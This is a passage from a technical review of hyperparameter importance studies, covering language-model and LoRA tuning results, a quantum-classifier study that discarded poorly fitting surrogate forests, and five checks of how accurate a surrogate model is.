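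*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) applies Optuna's functional ANOVA to grid searches on small language models. The learning rate was always the most important hyperparameter, followed by its schedule, mainly the length of the decay at the end of training. Weight decay mattered little, which the paper attributes to the small size of the models. The range of weight decay values tested could be another reason. The fuller of the paper's two grids included only 0, 0.00001 and 0.01, while Lourie and colleagues searched values up to 1 for their small language model.

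Several recent studies concern LoRA, which adapts a language model to a task by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. *PLoRA* (2025) reports experiments that started from the best configuration found for Qwen-2.5 models and changed one hyperparameter at a time. Accuracy varied by up to 14.2 percentage points with the learning rate, 13.1 with the rank (the size of the added matrices), 11.3 with the batch size and 5.9 with alpha, which scales the matrices' effect. These differences were measured between real training runs, so they involve no surrogate error. But they apply only near good configurations, and each is a maximum, so it depends on the worst value tried.

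Two studies from February 2026 give different advice about LoRA's batch size. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) recommends fixing it and tuning the learning rate first when resources are limited, although too large a batch lowers the best result that tuning can reach. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) calls the batch size a critical and overlooked hyperparameter, and traces conflicting claims about LoRA variants to it. Both could be right, because the effect of batch size can depend on the learning rate. In the table of six losses, for instance, the batch size matters only at the high learning rate. Experimenters who compare methods at one fixed learning rate may therefore see a large batch-size effect that mostly disappears when they tune the learning rate for each batch size.

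### Discarding poor surrogates

Few of these studies report how well their surrogates predict. Moussa, van Rijn and colleagues (2022) explicitly checked this in *Hyperparameter Importance of Quantum Neural Networks Across Small Datasets*. They simulated quantum circuits used as classifiers, with ten hyperparameters, and tried 1,000 random configurations on each of seven data sets. They then cross-validated each surrogate forest and dropped any data set whose forest explained less than 75% of the variance.

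| Data set | Variance explained | Typical error (points of accuracy) | Spread of accuracies (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| breast-w | 87% | 4.4 | 11.9 |
| phoneme | 86% | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| banknote-authentication | 86% | 5.1 | 13.5 |
| wilt | 79% | 5.2 | 11.3 |
| diabetes | 78% | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| blood-transfusion | 61% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ilpd | 19% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last column gives the approximate standard deviation, calculated from the other two columns. The forests for the two discarded data sets, blood-transfusion and ilpd, had the smallest errors. They explained little of the variance because nearly every configuration had the same accuracy. Leaving these data sets out was still right, since their importance shares would have divided up a variation of less than one percentage point, much of it probably noise. However, they may be the most useful result in the table for someone deciding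 whether to tune at all.

On the other five data sets, the learning rate was the most important hyperparameter, and the circuit's depth and the way it encodes the data were also in the top group. The type of gate that links the quantum bits was among the least important.

Moussa and colleagues also repeated van Rijn and Hutter's test, fixing one hyperparameter at a time and tuning the rest, but they used the forest's predictions because new runs would have taken too long. One cross-validated run took 262 minutes on average, and the full test would have needed about 38 searches of up to 500 runs for each data set, or up to nine and a half years of computing per data set. The resulting ranking was nearly the same as the one based on variance, so the ranking doesn't depend much on which of the two measures is used. The comparison can't detect errors in the forest, because both rankings come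 from the same forest.

### Five checks

An analyst can combine these methods. The most useful first step is to test the surrogate's accuracy, since the other checks are hard to interpret if the surrogate is inaccurate.

1. *Error on fresh, uniformly drawn runs.* Train the model at new random configurations and compare the scores with the surrogate's predictions. This detects a surrogate that is wrong over a large part of the search space, including regions that an optimizer avoided. With 50 runs and roughly normal errors, the estimated mean squared error has a standard error of about 20%. The check can miss failures in small corners, and it doesn't show which share is wrong. Even a surrogate that explains 75% of the variance could, in the worst case that Panin's bound allows, have a share that is off by 50 percentage points.

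2. *A second kind of surrogate.* Fit both a forest and a Gaussian process to the same runs and compare the shares. A large difference shows that the result depends on the surrogate's assumptions, for example because the forest has missed a pure interaction. This needs no new training. It misses errors that both surrogates make, which are likely where there are no runs or where seed noise looks like an effect.

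3. *Posterior or bootstrap intervals.* A Gaussian process gives intervals for its shares directly. For a forest, the analyst can draw a new sample of the same size from the runs, with replacement, then refit the forest and recalculate the shares, and repeat this many times. Wide intervals reveal shares that depend on a few runs. But no resample contains a region that the log never covered, so a narrow interval can lie far from the truth. Resampling with replacement also creates exact copies of runs, which look like repeats without seed noise. Random subsets avoid this, and several independent logs, like the 25 per data set for Auto-WEKA, are better still because they also show the effect of the choice of runs.

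4. *Subsampling a complete grid.* Take a published grid for a similar model, such as one of those from Dick and Lonsway, who calculate main-effect shares from all the configurations. Draw as many configurations as the real log contains, fit the surrogate, compare its shares with the true ones, and repeat. This detects systematic errors in the whole procedure at that number of runs. Running an optimizer on the grid instead of drawing at random also shows the bias from adaptive sampling. A large grid is a more realistic test, since 100 runs cover 35% of the topic-finding grid but only 0.16% of one with 62,208 configurations. The check misses whatever differs between the published model and the analyst's own, and anything that happens between the grid's values.

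5. *New training runs that change only the hyperparameter in question.* Train at a random configuration, then draw a new value for that one hyperparameter and train again with a different seed. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the variance behind the hyperparameter's total share, plus the noise variance. This doesn't use the surrogate at all, so it can detect any kind of surrogate error. It can't separate a main effect from interactions, and it is imprecise for small shares.

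For example, suppose the variance between configurations is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, both known from earlier runs. If 40 pairs have an average squared difference of 0.8, half of that is 0.4, and subtracting the noise leaves 0.3, a total share of 30%. With roughly normal differences, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the true total share is probably between 12% and 48%. A surrogate that gives the hyperparameter a total share of 2% is then almost certainly wrong about it, even if its predictions are accurate on average. If the first run of each pair comes from an existing random search, this check takes only 40 new runs.
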